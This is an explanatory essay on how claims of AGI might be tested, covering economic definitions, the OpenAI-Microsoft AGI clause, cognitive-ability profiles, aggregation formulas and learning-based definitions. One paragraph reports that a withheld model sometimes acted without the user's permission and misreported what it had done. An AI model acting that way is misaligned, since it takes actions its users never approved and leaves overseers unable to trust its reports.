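Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a much smaller test, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the coffee machine, the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. Almost anyone could judge the result, but the tester would still have to decide how many homes to try and whether the machine may ask where things are.

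The coffee test is easy to run, but neither passing nor failing it is strong evidence about broad ability. A robot trained only in kitchens might pass and still be useless elsewhere. A language model without arms would fail however much it knew about coffee. In Duhem's terms, the prediction that a system with broad ability will pass also depends on the auxiliary assumption that it has an adequate body.

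| | OpenAI's charter | Levels of AGI | Employment test | Coffee test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | economically valuable work, otherwise open | cognitive tasks, otherwise open | ordinary human jobs | making coffee |
| Weights | open | open | open: kinds of job or numbers of workers | only one task |
| Comparison class | "humans" | skilled adults, or unskilled ones at the lowest level | whatever counts as acceptable work | open, presumably any adult |
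| Cost | open | open | open | open |
| Help allowed | little ("highly autonomous") | separate scale | open | open |
| Ability or adoption | apparently ability | ability | ability | ability |

### What recent results can support

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which the company lists under professional work. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1%. On Agents' Last Exam, listed under computer use, Astra scored 59.3% and Sol 53.6%. These results are evidence of whether a system can complete work-like tasks at all, and they suggest rapid progress on at least one set of such tasks.

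The scores don't show whether Astra can "outperform humans", because OpenAI compared it only with other models. Without scores for people on the same tasks, a reader can't tell whether 41.4% is far below what a competent office worker would score or above it. OpenAI also didn't relate the tasks to shares of wages or hours, so the scores can't show whether Astra outperforms humans at "most" work.

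Two studies from 2025 used human work as the standard. *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues), from OpenAI, covered 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues) used 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, and tested whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system met this standard in 2.5% of projects.

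Both figures are about a year old and don't show the limits of current models. But they were published within weeks of each other, and the difference between them has a lot to do with the choice of tasks. *GDPval* mostly gave models a well-described assignment with the necessary files, while many of the freelance projects were longer and involved work such as animation or architectural design. Treating one set or the other as a sample of "economically valuable work" would have led to very different conclusions.

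Cost requires its own evidence. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens of input to Astra and $50 per million tokens of output, so a task with 200,000 tokens of input and 40,000 of output costs $4. That looks unbeatable if a worker charges $50. But suppose the system succeeds 40% of the time, and a person has to spend $20 worth of time checking each attempt. If attempts are independent and the checker is always right, the expected cost of one good result is

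$$\frac{c + k}{p} = \frac{4 + 20}{0.4} = 60$$

dollars, where $c$ is the cost of an attempt, $k$ the cost of checking it and $p$ the success rate. The worker is cheaper. At a success rate of 80%, the system would cost $30 and win. (One definition used in surveys of AI researchers does settle this parameter, since it requires unaided machines to do every task better *and* more cheaply than workers.)

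The most telling evidence on "highly autonomous" may be OpenAI's decision on September 28 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety systems, explained that in tests the model sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission and didn't always report accurately what it had done. This is a great deal of autonomy in one sense, but too little in the sense that matters to an employer, because someone has to keep watching the model.

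Infobae distinguishes AI that does well-defined tasks under supervision from AI that can be trusted to work alone. It suggests that Brockman very probably meant the supervised kind. If so, his claim could be true even if AI does not meet the charter's definition.

None of these results shows that a system has replaced workers, which is why Aguilera Briones left open whether the economic definitions had been met. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar firms with and without the system and check whether those that use it produce the same output with fewer paid hours. Employment figures alone can mislead. If a translation agency uses the system to halve the hours per page and then sells twice as many pages, it employs as many translators as before, although the system has taken over half the work on each page. If the agency lays people off, the cause might be the system or weak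 sales.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a lot of money depended on the meaning of AGI. OpenAI began as a non-profit but needed far more capital for computing than donations could supply. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* says the company added a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft, which also supplied computing power and got access to OpenAI's technology in return. OpenAI wrote at the time that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI.

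The charter's wording is a poor basis for such a contract, for the reasons above. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement used a more concrete criterion. Under it, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this threshold supplemented the requirement of outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work rather than replacing it.

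If the threshold means profits that OpenAI has actually earned, accountants can check it. But Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported a net income of about $100 billion for 2024 alone, and nobody took this as evidence that Google had built AGI. Most of Alphabet's revenue came from advertising. A company could also build a system that does every human job, give it away and earn nothing.

The amount came from the limit on what early investors could earn, not from a theory of intelligence. Under this definition, AGI would have arrived sooner if they had negotiated a lower limit. Sums of this size were ordinary business targets for the people involved. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that the $92 billion target appeared in Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, around the time of the agreement.

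The reported phrase "ability to generate" also weakens the threshold's main advantage, because accountants can audit past profits but not a forecast of what a system could generate. Microsoft and OpenAI could have disagreed about that forecast as much as about the charter.

Under a new agreement between the companies in October 2025, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft now had less to lose from that decision, because its rights to OpenAI's models and products ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI.

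The announcement named neither the panel's members nor the standard they would apply. A panel can end a dispute by ruling on it, but nobody outside it could have listed in advance which observations would lead it to reject the claim.

A joint statement in February 2026 left the contractual definition and the procedure unchanged, but the companies amended the agreement again on April 27. Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies scrapped the clause. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the paper that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty". The Information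 later put the cap at $38 billion, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks*. The payments now depend on a date and a sum of money, which leave little room for dispute, unlike the arrival of AGI.

By the time of the Astra launch, no payment depended on the term "AGI". When a journalist asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that it has become a marketing term. That may be too cynical about Brockman's motives, but if AGI is a spiritual concept, no test can refute a claim to have achieved it.

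### Why count work at all?

Despite these problems, economic definitions are useful because they relate directly to what most people who ask about AGI want to know, such as whether they will keep their jobs or what a company will be worth. Similarly, a government planning unemployment insurance needs to know how many paid hours machines can take over. A puzzle score is relevant to these questions only if a further argument connects it to them.

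Real work is also harder to game than a puzzle test. A developer can generate a million puzzles in the format of a known test and train a model on them. In real work, the mix of tasks keeps changing, and new material such as next month's accounts isn't in anyone's training data. Clients will also complain if they have paid for bad work. These protections apply only to work that real clients need. Once someone turns a set of work tasks into a fixed benchmark, developers can train for it too.

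Evidence from actual use arrives late, since firms need months or years to reorganize around a new system. People who have to decide beforehand whether a model is safe to build or release can't wait for it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* therefore proposes perplexity, alongside other evaluations, for shared capability thresholds, rather than the charter's definition. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers can measure it during training, before the model has done any work, but someone then has to show what a given value implies about the model's abilities.

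The system itself also changes the weights, because employers pay less for a task once a machine does it cheaply. Suppose that in the economy of ten tasks, competition from the system cuts the wages for its six tasks from $45 million to $15 million, while the other four still pay $55 million. The system's share of the work by wages then falls from 45% to 21%, which puts it further from AGI by this measure, although it does the same tasks as before.

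To avoid this, testers can fix the weights at a date before the system arrives, for instance by using 2025 wages. The choice of date can change the result greatly. In 1800 most American workers were farmers, and machines have since taken over most of that labour. With weights from 1800, machines would have counted as outperforming humans at most work long ago, even though they were a large collection of tractors, harvesters and pumps, none of which could do much else.

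## Can AGI be tested as a profile of human mental abilities?

People who think AGI should mean something like a human mind can test a system for each mental ability that people have, instead of asking whether it can do paid work. A harvester can replace fifty farm workers, but it would fail every part of an intelligence test. Psychologists have tested people's mental abilities for more than a century, so a list of abilities and many of the tests already exist.

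Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a score in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They don't claim that the score predicts automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

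### The theory behind the tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists call this the positive manifold. They study it with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden variables, or factors, that would account for the correlations among many scores. Suppose 1,000 people take tests of vocabulary, history, mental rotation and jigsaw puzzles. If all four scores correlate, but the correlations are strongest between vocabulary and history and between rotation and jigsaws, one general factor and two narrower ones would describe the results well.

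The general factor is known as *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the strongest factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. This pattern is well established, but psychologists disagree about what causes it. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that tests would also correlate if each drew on many small processes and shared some of them with other tests. In that case, *g* would only be a useful average.

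The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges mental abilities on three levels. The top level is *g*. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized knowledge (what someone has learned). The bottom level contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as finding one's way through a maze on paper. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme at least roughly. Kevin McGrew, who merged John Carroll's model with the older one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, also worked on the AGI definition.

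### From ten domains to one score

Hendrycks and colleagues took ten domains from CHC theory and gave each a weight of 10%. They left out smell, touch and movement because they wanted to measure mental ability rather than sensors and limbs. They graded two models, and the table shows how much of each domain each model had mastered.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
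| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a text | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | solve a problem in probability | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out from clues which friend comes from Shanghai | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | recall yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
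| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses of a pencil | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | copy as much text as possible in a minute | 30% | 30% |
| **AGI score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain is divided into weighted parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of deduction (2 points), induction (4), working out what other people know or believe (2), planning (1) and adaptation (1). GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and judging other people's beliefs, and half marks for induction. It got nothing for adaptation, where the test-taker sorts cards and has to discover the sorting rule from feedback.

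GPT-5's most striking score is its 0% for long-term memory storage. The tasks require a system to retain new information across sessions, such as summarizing the end of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before. People often work around this weakness by putting a lot of old text into the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and can't hold the experience of days or weeks. They also argue that web search similarly hides a model's tendency to make up facts. GPT-5 got no credit for avoiding made-up facts either.

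The definition comes with task descriptions and examples, but no fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for a developer to train for the test. People also have to grade each system themselves, and two graders might give the same system 52% and 61%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment was reasonable.

A well-educated adult might not score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a full score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree requires. A history professor who can't keep a beat and has forgotten her calculus would lose a few points. A system that exactly matched her would match a well-educated adult, as the definition requires, but would not reach the score that signifies AGI.

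Aguilera Briones finds another gap in the definition, which doesn't require a system to act on its own but also doesn't specify whether one that performs only when prompted should pass.

In August 2026, the project page by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Researchers who use the ten domains still rely on the 2025 scores, as in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). The 57% score describes a model from 2025, so it doesn't measure how far today's systems are from AGI. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but the two scores on the page can't show whether they were right.

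### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues object that earlier attempts, including this one, lack robust comparisons with people. Their framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, also has ten parts, called faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition includes noticing that one doesn't know something, and executive functions include planning and resisting an impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic ones.

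Burnell and colleagues leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still want testers to report it. They assess how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. A system that writes notes to itself and reads them later could therefore do well on DeepMind's memory faculty, but Hendrycks and colleagues might regard the notes as a contortion.

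Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, in several formats. The tasks should be private, so that nobody can train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Then a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be representative of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, testers calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms in each faculty. For example, a system might outperform 95% of people at memory but only 20% at social cognition.

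Burnell and colleagues propose no overall score or threshold for AGI, but they describe some profiles that would be informative. A system below the median person on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties can match "at least 50% of the human sample". A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone.

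The description of the system that scores above all ten medians is misleading, because few people are above the median on everything. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. They are surely related, but even if each pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only about one in eleven would be. On those assumptions, a system that passes this standard is more consistently good than roughly 90% of people, and a system that falls slightly below the median on one faculty has a kind of weakness that nearly everyone has.

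The framework would make claims about AGI much easier to test, but the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Several faculties lacked good tests, so Burnell and colleagues announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for benchmarks of the five with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. It ran from March 17 to April 16, 2026, with results due on June 1. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one entrant's contribution on executive functions. Outside the competition, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) presents NeuroCognition, a set of basic cognitive tasks that draws on neuropsychology. Before any such benchmark could be part of a DeepMind profile, someone would still have to give it to a representative sample of adults.

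### How to turn ten numbers into one

An aggregation rule is a formula that turns many scores into one score or verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean. GPT-5's ten scores (90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30) add up to 570, so its mean is 57.

This rule lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system with 100% in nine domains and 0% in long-term memory storage would score 90%, even though it would forget every conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar example, call the condition "amnesia", and recommend reporting the whole profile, but many people will quote only the total.

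One can also take the lowest of the ten scores. For GPT-5 that is 0, and it would still be 0 if every other score doubled. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is a compromise. Low scores reduce it more than they reduce the arithmetic mean, but it still takes all ten into account. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so people usually replace zeros with a small number. GPT-5 gets about 39 if that number is 1% but only about 15 if it is 0.0001%, and nobody can measure memory finely enough to choose between the two.

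Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts all these rules into one formula, the generalized mean. To apply it, one first raises every score below some tiny number to that number, which gets rid of the zeros. For the resulting scores $m_1, \dots, m_n$, the generalized mean is

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{m_1^p + m_2^p + \dots + m_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $p$ sets how far strengths may compensate for weaknesses. At $p = 1$ the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as $p$ approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. At $p = -1$ it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. To avoid choosing one value, Fourati averages over the range from −1 to 1:

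$$\mathrm{AGI}_{\mathrm{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} \mathrm{AGI}_p \, dp$$

This gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. (Fourati used an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5 had 58%.) A system with nine perfect scores and no long-term memory storage would get about 38% instead of 90%.

Fourati argues that mental abilities depend on each other, so a system with a severe weakness in one can't make full use of the rest. That seems right for some pairs of abilities. A system that can't remember last week will struggle to run a project however well it reasons. But the formula treats all ten domains alike, and it's less obvious that poor hearing should reduce the value of mathematical ability.

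The range for $p$ is also a choice. Averaging from 0 to 1 instead gives GPT-5 about 45%. Fourati points out that 24% is close to the 18% and 10% that two versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on another hard reasoning test. This is weak support, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them. With easier puzzles, 57% might have looked like the better match.

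Scores under the strict rules also depend on how the domains are divided. McGrew's older list of broad abilities, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* summarizes, treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. If we merge the storage and retrieval domains and average their scores, GPT-5 has 20% in long-term memory and no zeros left. Its arithmetic mean over the resulting nine domains rises only from 57 to 61, but its geometric mean rises from 15 to 54.

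A real improvement in memory would have a similar effect. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5, labelled "GPT-6?", that differs only in scoring 30% for long-term memory storage. (It is unrelated to the later GPT-6 Astra.) By the same arithmetic, its geometric mean would be about 54 and its arithmetic mean 60. The rules would therefore give different measures of its progress from the same ten scores.

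The choice of aggregation rule doesn't affect whether a system *is* AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. No domain score can exceed 100%, so the arithmetic mean is 100% only if all ten scores are, and then every other rule gives 100% too. A single domain score below 100% therefore refutes the claim that a system is AGI. The rule matters only for statements such as "GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI", which have no clear meaning until someone specifies and justifies the rule.

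### Does a human test measure the same thing in a model?

Suppose someone gives an arithmetic test with long English word problems to native speakers and to recent immigrants. The immigrants may score lower even if they are equally good at arithmetic, because for them the test also measures English. Psychologists say that such a test lacks measurement invariance. A test is invariant if two people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write this as

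$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

where $X$ is the test result, $\xi$ the underlying ability, $y$ a level of that ability, $g$ the group and $F$ the probability distribution of results. Nobody can observe $\xi$ directly, so in practice researchers estimate how strongly each question depends on the ability within each group, a number known as the question's loading, and check whether the loadings agree.

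Sühr and colleagues argue that human tests may not measure the same thing in language models as in people, and that researchers should check whether they do before interpreting a model's score as a measure of a human trait. The tests' designers chose questions based on how people's answers correlate. Those correlations might not hold for a model, which differs from the people sampled in almost every respect. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both this critique and *A Definition of AGI*.

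A person putting a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order has to hold them in working memory, and people who are good at this also tend to reason well. A model has the list in its input the whole time. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text and 0% for on-the-spot reasoning, which would be a very odd combination in a person. One model isn't enough to estimate a correlation, but the result suggests that the task may require a different ability from a model than from a person.

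The clearest evidence comes from personality questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that factor loadings from models' answers differ substantially from human ones. According to the summary in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, a bias of up to 1.5 points.

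This bias may not show in the total score. If a model gives 4 out of 5 both to "I am talkative" and to "I am quiet", the scoring reverses the second answer to a 2. The average is 3, so the model appears as sociable as an ordinary person. As Sühr and colleagues point out, an average similar to the human one is therefore poor evidence that a model has a personality.

It's unclear how much of this carries over to tests of ability, because a model can't solve a calculus problem by agreeing with it. A correct solution shows at least that the model can produce one, which a self-description doesn't show.

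### What the correlations among models look like

Researchers can test whether the CHC structure holds for models by applying factor analysis to the models' test scores. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac did this with 591 models and 12 tests they had matched to four CHC abilities. As in people, the scores correlated positively and there was a strong general factor. But specialist knowledge formed a single factor with reading and writing, which CHC theory treats as a separate ability.

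Later studies also found a strong general factor, often stronger than the human one. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The figure was almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026). Krakauer found 90% among the 19 models that had results on all five benchmarks.

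The number of factors is less certain. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* retains three, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) retains five. The counts differ partly because the studies use different benchmarks, but the statistical method also matters. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains that one common criterion favors adding factors even when they account for very little of the variation in scores, and that methods that force the factors to be uncorrelated can hide a strong general factor.

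The general factor in Krakauer's models may not mean that models have more general intelligence than people, because the models came out over several years. Developers made them larger and trained them better during that time, so later models did better at nearly everything. Children of different ages would show a similar pattern, because ten-year-olds do better than five-year-olds at both spelling and jigsaws. When Krakauer removed the effect of release dates, the general factor still accounted for 77%. What remains might reflect a shared ability, or just size and amount of training. Ilić and Gignac prefer the term "achievement", meaning that the scores may mostly reflect what models have learned rather than how well they handle new problems.

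Krakauer also looks for specialization beneath the general factor. In eight models from 2023 and early 2024, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks. In four models from late 2024 and 2025, when developers had begun to train models for long chains of thought, it accounted for only 64%. Four models is a very small sample, and Krakauer calls such results provisional.

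After Krakauer subtracted the general factor, seven of the ten correlations among the five benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. Much of this is probably an artefact of the subtraction rather than evidence that models trade one ability for another. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to the general factor, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so they correlate at about −0.25 on average even without any specialization. The more interesting result is that two of the hardest benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in science, still correlated positively, although this correlation was much weaker in the later of the two periods that Krakauer could compare.

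These studies provide little evidence about most of the ten domains, because they mainly cover knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning with text. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got 0% for long-term memory storage, and a test on which every model gets the same score can't correlate with anything. For the same reason, a strong general factor is compatible with GPT-5's very uneven profile. The factor describes differences between models, so a weakness that all of them share doesn't show up in it.

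Another problem is that nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be. Sühr and colleagues note that one leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals. Treating them as 4,500 separate test-takers is a bit like studying human intelligence in a sample drawn mostly from a few families.

### What defenders can reply

One reply is that the method may be to blame for a poor fit. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that factor models of human personality fit AI models' answers to personality questionnaires poorly, but that a method designed for machines, which infers values from free text, largely reproduced the structure of a standard theory of human values. Perhaps better tests of AI models' abilities would also reveal a structure closer to the human one. But until someone builds such tests and shows this, any bad result can be blamed on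 the method.

A better reply is that the definitions don't need invariance, because they only state what a system must be able to do. Burnell and colleagues ask what a system can accomplish, not how. If an adult can recall yesterday's conversation and a model can't, the model fails to match the adult, whatever "memory" means inside a neural network.

Researchers can report which working-memory tasks GPT-5 passed and which it failed without showing measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same property in the same way in each group. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) states that invariance becomes necessary when researchers compare groups and interpret a difference in scores as a difference in the underlying property. The claim that GPT-5 has 40% of an adult's working memory requires invariance because it interprets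 scores in this way.

Benchmarks can also be useful for ranking models. Sühr and colleagues agree that rankings often stay the same when researchers rebuild a test with new questions, even when the percentage scores change. But they say this holds only for models with the same training data, so this stability offers little support for ranking a model against a person.

Under the modest reading, a profile may predict very little. In people, a high reasoning score is informative because it predicts how well they will do at school and at work. Burnell and colleagues expect scores to be predictive for AI systems too, for instance that a system that plans badly will struggle with long tasks, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate this. Researchers could measure the planning scores of many systems, use them to predict which systems will fail at month-long projects, and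 check the results. If the predictions were no more accurate than those based on a model's size or release date, the planning score would not have improved the forecast.

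## Can AGI be tested as the ability to learn new skills?

A profile of abilities records what a system can do when tested. But someone who has played chess for thirty years will beat a child who learned the rules yesterday, and few people would conclude from this that the adult is more intelligent. Some researchers therefore think a test of general intelligence should look at how a system handles tasks that are new to it.

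Two definitions of AGI as the ability to learn new skills have shaped the debate. One is a formula that covers every possible task, but nobody can calculate it. The other led to the ARC-AGI benchmarks, on which GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores in September 2026.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter summarized more than 70 definitions of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this among the definitions closest to a consensus. Legg and Hutter expressed the definition mathematically in *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

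They define an agent as anything that chooses actions, and an environment as anything that returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and the agent guesses the number of heads and keeps the coins if it's right. With fair coins it's best to always guess one head, but an agent that notices a bias can do better by changing its guess. Almost any game, exam or job fits this description if we choose suitable rewards.

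The formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

or, read aloud, "upsilon of pi equals the sum, over every mu in E, of two to the minus K of mu, times V of pi in mu".

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\pi$ (pi) | the agent |
| $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon of pi) | the agent's universal intelligence |
| $\mu$ (mu) | one environment |
| $E$ | all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
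| $\sum$ (the sum) | add up the results for all these environments |
| $K(\mu)$ (K of mu) | the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| $2^{-K(\mu)}$ (two to the minus K of mu) | the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit |
| $V_\mu^\pi$ (V of pi in mu) | the total reward the agent can expect in that environment |

Legg and Hutter's measure resembles Majumdar's average over tasks, but it weights by simplicity instead of wages or somebody's preferences. Legg and Hutter chose simplicity because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and continues with 58. If simple environments count more, agents that expect simple patterns will tend to score higher.

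Suppose one environment has a complexity of 3 bits and another 20. Their weights are 1/8 and about one in a million, so an agent that succeeds only in the simple environment scores far higher than one that succeeds only in the complex one. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would therefore have a very low universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter argue that even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to rewards would score higher, because it would learn a little in almost every environment.

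### Why nobody can calculate the score

Suppose a tester has found a 50-bit program that describes an environment. To confirm that the environment's complexity is 50 bits, the tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. So nobody can compute $K$ in general, or the weights that depend on it.

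Legg and Hutter accept this and call their formula a definition, not a practical test. They compare defining intelligence to defining randomness. No finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random, and if we defined "random" as passing a fixed set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. They conclude that we should keep the concept and improve the tests. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) tries to improve them, and concedes that the original measure isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly.

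A more serious problem is that the ranking of agents depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. A program's length depends on this choice. The rules of chess might take 1,000 bits on one machine and only 5 on another that has a built-in instruction for chess. Switching machines changes each complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. A difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of a million, so the choice of machine matters here even though it is harmless for many other purposes.

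Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine could change the order of agents, but expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the choice of machine can matter a great deal. Suppose an environment has two buttons, and an agent gets the maximum reward forever if it first presses the left one and nothing ever if it first presses the right one. Some reference machines give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that presses left then scores above 0.999 and every agent that presses right scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do. A machine that gives the same weight to an environment with the buttons swapped reverses the ranking.

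Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to zero on another. They also proved that for any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some machine gives it almost the highest score. These machines are contrived, but nobody has found an accepted rule for excluding them. If we allow only machines with a short translation to some standard machine, we still have to choose the standard. Two people who accept the formula could therefore rank a language model and a program that does nothing in opposite orders, with no mathematical mistake by either.

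Another objection, from *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), is that an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex. The exact cutoff presumably depends on the machine too. A hospital is a very complex environment, so a high score might be weak evidence that a system could run one.

### Learning more from less

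The AI researcher François Chollet rejected the idea of one scale for all possible minds. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that we can only assess intelligence meaningfully for tasks that matter to people. He also argued that skill at a task isn't intelligence, because a developer can "buy" skill with built-in rules or unlimited training data. On his definition, intelligence is how efficiently a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

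$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and a system's intelligence is the average over tasks, weighted by how much we value each one.

Priors are the useful information about the task that a system has before it starts. Experience is the useful new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how much the final test differs from what the system's original design and practice prepared it for. If the developer has built in the solution, generalization difficulty is close to zero, and the system gets hardly any credit even for a perfect performance.

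Suppose two systems learn the same unfamiliar card game equally well. Both start with priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.3 and the other 0.7. Adding priors and experience gives denominators of 0.4 and 0.8, so the faster learner counts as twice as intelligent on this task.

Chollet's definition of intelligence and Legg and Hutter's differ more over what a system knew beforehand than over efficiency. Chollet divides by this prior knowledge, while Legg and Hutter measure only how well the system does. They do seem to disagree with Chollet about efficiency, which they don't consider part of the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they write, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. But Chollet's formula doesn't count brain size, energy or computing power either, only information, and an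 agent that learns quickly from few observations also tends to do well on Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence.

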